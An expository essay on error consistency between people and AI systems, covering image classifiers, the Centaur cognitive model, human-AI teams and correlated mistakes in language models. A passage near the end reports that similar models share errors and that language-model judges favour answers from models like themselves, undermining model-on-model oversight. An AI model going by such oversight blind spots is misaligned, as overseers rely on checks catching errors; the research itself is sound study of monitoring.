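Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure they call error consistency. Two observers, who may be people or machines, respond to the same items. They agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the observers would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

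Suppose two observers each identify 90 out of 100 photographs correctly, and they agree on 90. They must both be wrong on five photographs, and each must be wrong alone on another five. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

If their mistakes were unrelated, the two observers would both fail on one photograph on average, and κ would be about 0. If they failed on the same ten, κ would be 1.

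In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the share of answers that one of two equally accurate observers would have to copy from the other to produce their level of agreement. For example, we would see a κ of 0.44 if the second observer copied 44% of the first one's answers and worked out the rest alone.

### People and image classifiers

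In the 2020 study, people and 16 image-classifying networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33, while a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of only 0.07. CORnet-S, which its designers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, slightly below that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so they failed on largely the same pictures.

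A year later, a much larger study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The most humanlike model was OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with text. Its κ with people was 0.28. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, got 83% of the images right, compared with 71% for CLIP, but its κ was only 0.17. More accurate models also made more humanlike mistakes on five of the image sets, but not on the other 12.

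Models have since caught up with people on even stranger images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced distortions that models were unlikely to have encountered in training, such as pictures rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, yet κ between models and people was still only 0 to 0.4.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 2021 image sets, grouping the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently humanlike, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. All the models tested are much older than current chat models, so the result is only weak evidence of how humanlike the newer models' mistakes would be.

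### Too few mistakes to compare

Error consistency becomes unreliable when mistakes are rare. Suppose two observers are each 99% accurate on 1,000 items, so each makes ten mistakes. If three of those mistakes fall on the same items, κ is 0.29, and if four do, it is 0.39. A single ambiguous photograph can change the result by 0.1. If only one observer makes mistakes, κ is zero however many there are, and if neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

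Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval can be 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between people and machines that researchers want to measure. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%. Very hard items don't help, because Xu and colleagues found that when distortions were so severe that people could only guess, they no longer agreed much even with one another.

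Researchers therefore have to use items of medium difficulty, which for object recognition means distorted pictures. The results may not apply to ordinary photographs, which people and models rarely get wrong.

A gap in accuracy also limits κ. Suppose a person gets 75% of the items right and a model gets 95%, and the person also fails on every item the model gets wrong. They agree on 80% of the items, and their expected agreement is 72.5%, so κ is only 0.27, the highest value possible for a model with that accuracy. Some of the low values for very accurate models may therefore reflect their accuracy rather than a different way of seeing.

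Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, and the main finding held. People still agreed with one another more than with any model. But many differences between models were not statistically significant, so when models are ranked by how humanlike their mistakes are, much of the order may be due to chance.

### A model of the human mind

Human-like mistakes are easiest to defend when the machine is meant to explain or predict people. A program that never forgets anything is a bad theory of human memory, even if it would be useful for storing telephone numbers.

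The most ambitious attempt to build such a model is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur learned to predict each participant's next choice, whether or not it was a good one.

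The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. For each choice, they took the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur had given to the option the person picked, then averaged the results. Lower averages are better, and giving two options equal probability would score 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, specialized cognitive models 0.56, and the original Llama 0.58, which means they typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, 57%, and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

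Centaur also handled some changes to the experiments. Its training data included the two-step task with spaceships but not a version with magic carpets, on which it scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialized model.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, because Centaur can see everything the participant has done so far. Binz and colleagues therefore had it play alone, with only its own earlier choices to go on. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever worked, and some do both. Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) counts every departure from planning as an error. By that definition, Centaur reproduced both the average human score and the human pattern of error.

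Like people, Centaur also had more trouble predicting an artificial player than a human one. In a study based on economic games, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial player. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% of the time about the artificial player.

Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results by understanding the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in a garden and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. When Liu and Ding removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of key presses, it still beat them on two. Centaur must have been relying partly on patterns in the sequence, such as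 people's tendency to repeat their last choice.

Another condition replaced the instructions with a command always to answer J. Centaur's predictions mostly did not follow it, and they again beat those of the specialized models. This is weaker evidence against Centaur, because the transcript still showed the participant pressing both keys, so someone trying to predict that participant should ignore the command. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it did use the descriptions to some extent.

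More direct evidence that Centaur lacks some human limits comes from a memory test. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. A model of human memory has to reproduce its failures too, and Centaur did not do so in this test.

Other critics object that Centaur predicts behavior without explaining it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments as valuable but finds no theory in the model. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. Its makers can reply that they called it only a step toward a theory, and that psychologists can use an accurate predictor to find regularities a simpler theory has missed. That is a good reason to use Centaur when designing or analyzing experiments similar to those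 it learned from, but it doesn't justify replacing human participants with Centaur in a new kind of experiment, because nobody could tell which human limits it would lack.

### A tool that is right where people are wrong

Most people use AI models to get correct answers, not to learn how the mind works. A calculator that made arithmetic mistakes as often as people do would be a worse calculator. Similarly, Ullman notes that we might not want a self-driving car to misjudge a scene because of illusions that fool people. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can become better at recognizing objects without becoming more humanlike, partly by using cues that people ignore, such as the background.

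The best reply is that some human distortions are useful. People see exaggerated contrast where a light area meets a dark one, an effect called Mach bands. Yang and colleagues point out that this helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues, and suggest that AI systems may benefit from similar distortions. They also describe road markings that slow drivers down by making them feel they are going faster than they are.

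These examples show that a process that causes mistakes can be worth having, but not that the mistakes themselves are. Software can sharpen the edges in a scan and still keep the original brightness values, which a radiologist's eye can't do. The test of such software is how many tumors it finds, and misjudging the brightness of a gray square wouldn't help it find more.

Some tools need to predict human mistakes. A tutoring program should predict that a pupil will price the camera at 40 cents, and a road designer may want a tool that predicts which sign drivers will misread. But the tutoring program also has to avoid making the pupil's mistake itself. Watanabe's questions about which line "looks" longer and which "is" longer test for both abilities, and a good tool would answer both questions correctly.

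### Mistakes that people can anticipate

Even someone who wants only correct answers has a reason to care which mistakes remain. Users can't check everything a model produces, so they check where they expect mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that humanlike errors make a model more predictable. A manager who knows that people make mistakes in long calculations but not in short ones will check the long ones. If a model fails at random on both, the manager will miss its mistakes in the short ones.

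*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, tested several generations of models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The models failed more often on questions that people considered harder. But the newer models still made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, so users could not identify a safe set of easy questions. The newer models also avoided answering less often than earlier ones, and many of their additional answers were wrong but plausible. Human checkers often accepted wrong answers as correct.

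In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people judge what a model can do from the answers they have seen. People judge each other in a similar way. Someone who sees a student solve a hard physics problem will assume that the student can also do simple algebra. The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks, then calculated how well models would do on the questions that people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones, because their good answers to some questions led people to trust them on others that they could not answer.

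Both studies are about models from 2024 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The problem the studies describe could still get worse as models improve, because users who rarely see a mistake have less reason to check for them and less chance to learn where they occur.

These findings are a strong argument for making errors predictable, but they don't have to be human errors. Users of a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display quickly learn that it can't show a nine-digit answer, even though people don't have that limitation. Developers could make a model's failures easier to anticipate by having it express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, or by publishing predictions like those based on ADeLe's demand levels.

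Humanlike mistakes also have a serious disadvantage, because people are bad at catching mistakes they would make themselves. A user who thinks the camera costs 40 cents will accept that answer from a model, but would notice at once if the answer were 70 dollars. Knowing in advance that a kind of question is risky helps only if the user can then find the right answer.

### Different mistakes in a team

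If a person and a model fail on different items, each can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each examine 1,000 X-rays and say whether a bone is broken, and each gets 100 wrong. When they disagree, a specialist reviews the X-ray and is always right. When they agree, nobody looks again, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they share.

| Shared mistakes | κ | Disagreements | Accuracy with the specialist | Accuracy with a coin toss |
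|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 180 | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | −0.11 | 200 | 100% | 90% |

If the doctor's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, the team is wrong on only the ten X-rays that both misjudge. If the model made all the same mistakes as the doctor, it would add nothing. For this kind of work, a model with humanlike errors is a worse choice than an equally accurate model with different errors.

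As the last column shows, a team that settles its disagreements by tossing a coin is 90% accurate however much the mistakes overlap. Different mistakes are therefore valuable only when someone can tell who is right, a condition the argument leaves out. They also make more work for the specialist, who has to look at 180 X-rays instead of 100.

A large difference in ability makes the problem harder. If the model is right 99% of the time and the doctor 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 108 of the 1,000 X-rays. The doctor will be right on only nine of these. A doctor who always overrules the model will lower the team's accuracy from 99% to 90%.

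Real teams often lose accuracy in a similar way. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI alone, perhaps because those people were better at judging when to trust it. Making different mistakes can therefore help a team, but an employer can't assume it will just because κ is low.

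### Language models that fail together

The same reasoning applies to teams made up only of models. Developers often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have one model check another's work. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 90% of the time. According to the 2020 study of image classifiers, combining networks might help less than expected because the networks failed on the same pictures.

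Language models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answer options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

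Goel, Struber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Ordinary error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so they used a variant that compares the answers and adjusts for each model's accuracy. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that language models gave higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves.

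Some of the overlap in models' mistakes may come from the questions. An error in the answer key would make several good models appear to make the same mistake, and models that don't know an answer are likely to choose the same plausible wrong option. But a shared mistake does harm whatever its cause, because a second model that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it. Developers who use one model to supervise another therefore have reason to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap, as well as each model's accuracy. A person who is less accurate than either model may still notice a mistake that both make.

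### From shared mistakes to shared mechanisms

Researchers often take similar mistakes as a sign that two systems work similarly. The inference is reasonable for a mistake that few methods would produce. If two pupils both write that 17 × 6 is 4,012, a teacher will suspect that they used the same faulty method or that one copied from the other.

Most overlap is less distinctive, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs are clear and 20 are badly blurred. Two observers always recognize the clear ones, and each gets half of the blurred ones right, independently of the other. Each is 90% accurate, and on average they agree on 90 photographs, so κ is 0.44. This is the same value as in the first example, although these observers share only a difficulty with blurred photographs.

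Learning from the same information can also produce similar mistakes. The 2021 study of image classifiers compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures, in which a painting's style replaced the original textures. The table gives κ for each pair on five sets of images.

| | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
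|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Networks trained on the same images made more similar errors on all five sets, though the difference was small for silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different networks learn the same shortcuts from the same images. Language models may similarly pick up human mistakes from human writing, which is one possible source of their content effects and their humanlike answers about illusions.

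The 2020 paper acknowledges that similar errors don't prove a similar strategy, and gives the example of two programs that sort lists by different methods but always produce the same result. It also claims that two systems with a κ of zero can't be using the same strategy, which is too strong. Two copies of a program that each misread a random tenth of their items would have a κ of about zero, even though they work in exactly the same way.

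That explanation doesn't fit the image results. People agreed with one another well above chance, as did the networks, so both groups' mistakes were partly systematic. Yet people and networks hardly agreed with each other. Together, these results are good evidence that the two groups relied on different features of the pictures, much stronger evidence than a low κ between one person and one network would be.

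### Different mistakes and missing abilities

Conversely, some critics of AI conclude that a model lacks an ability altogether when it makes a mistake that no person would make, even if it usually gets such items right. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf criticize this reasoning in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging machines by standards that make sense only for humans, and they describe two forms of it.

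Testers can overlook auxiliary task demands. For example, asking small language models for judgments about grammar hid their knowledge of it. People can easily answer such questions, so a tester may not realize that the question itself is the obstacle. The models' mistakes were unlike human ones because the question was hard for them in a way that it isn't for people.

The other form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. Small networks can learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside one such network and found that it converted the numbers into waves and combined them with trigonometry. People don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers on the clock, so it would be odd to deny that the network can add them.

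Some unusual methods are also bad. The last-digit shortcut for sums, for example, was inadequate because it didn't work without answer options. Evaluators can apply the same standard to people, many of whom also use shortcuts that work only on familiar problems.

A mistake that no person would make is still a useful clue to a model's abilities. When GPT-4 listed odd numbers as members of a set of even ones, Arkoudas had good reason to look for similar failures. If they are common, the model is unreliable at that task, whatever the cause. If they are rare or disappear when the question changes form, the model probably has the ability and failed because of how the question was asked. Neither conclusion depends on whether a person would have made the same mistake.
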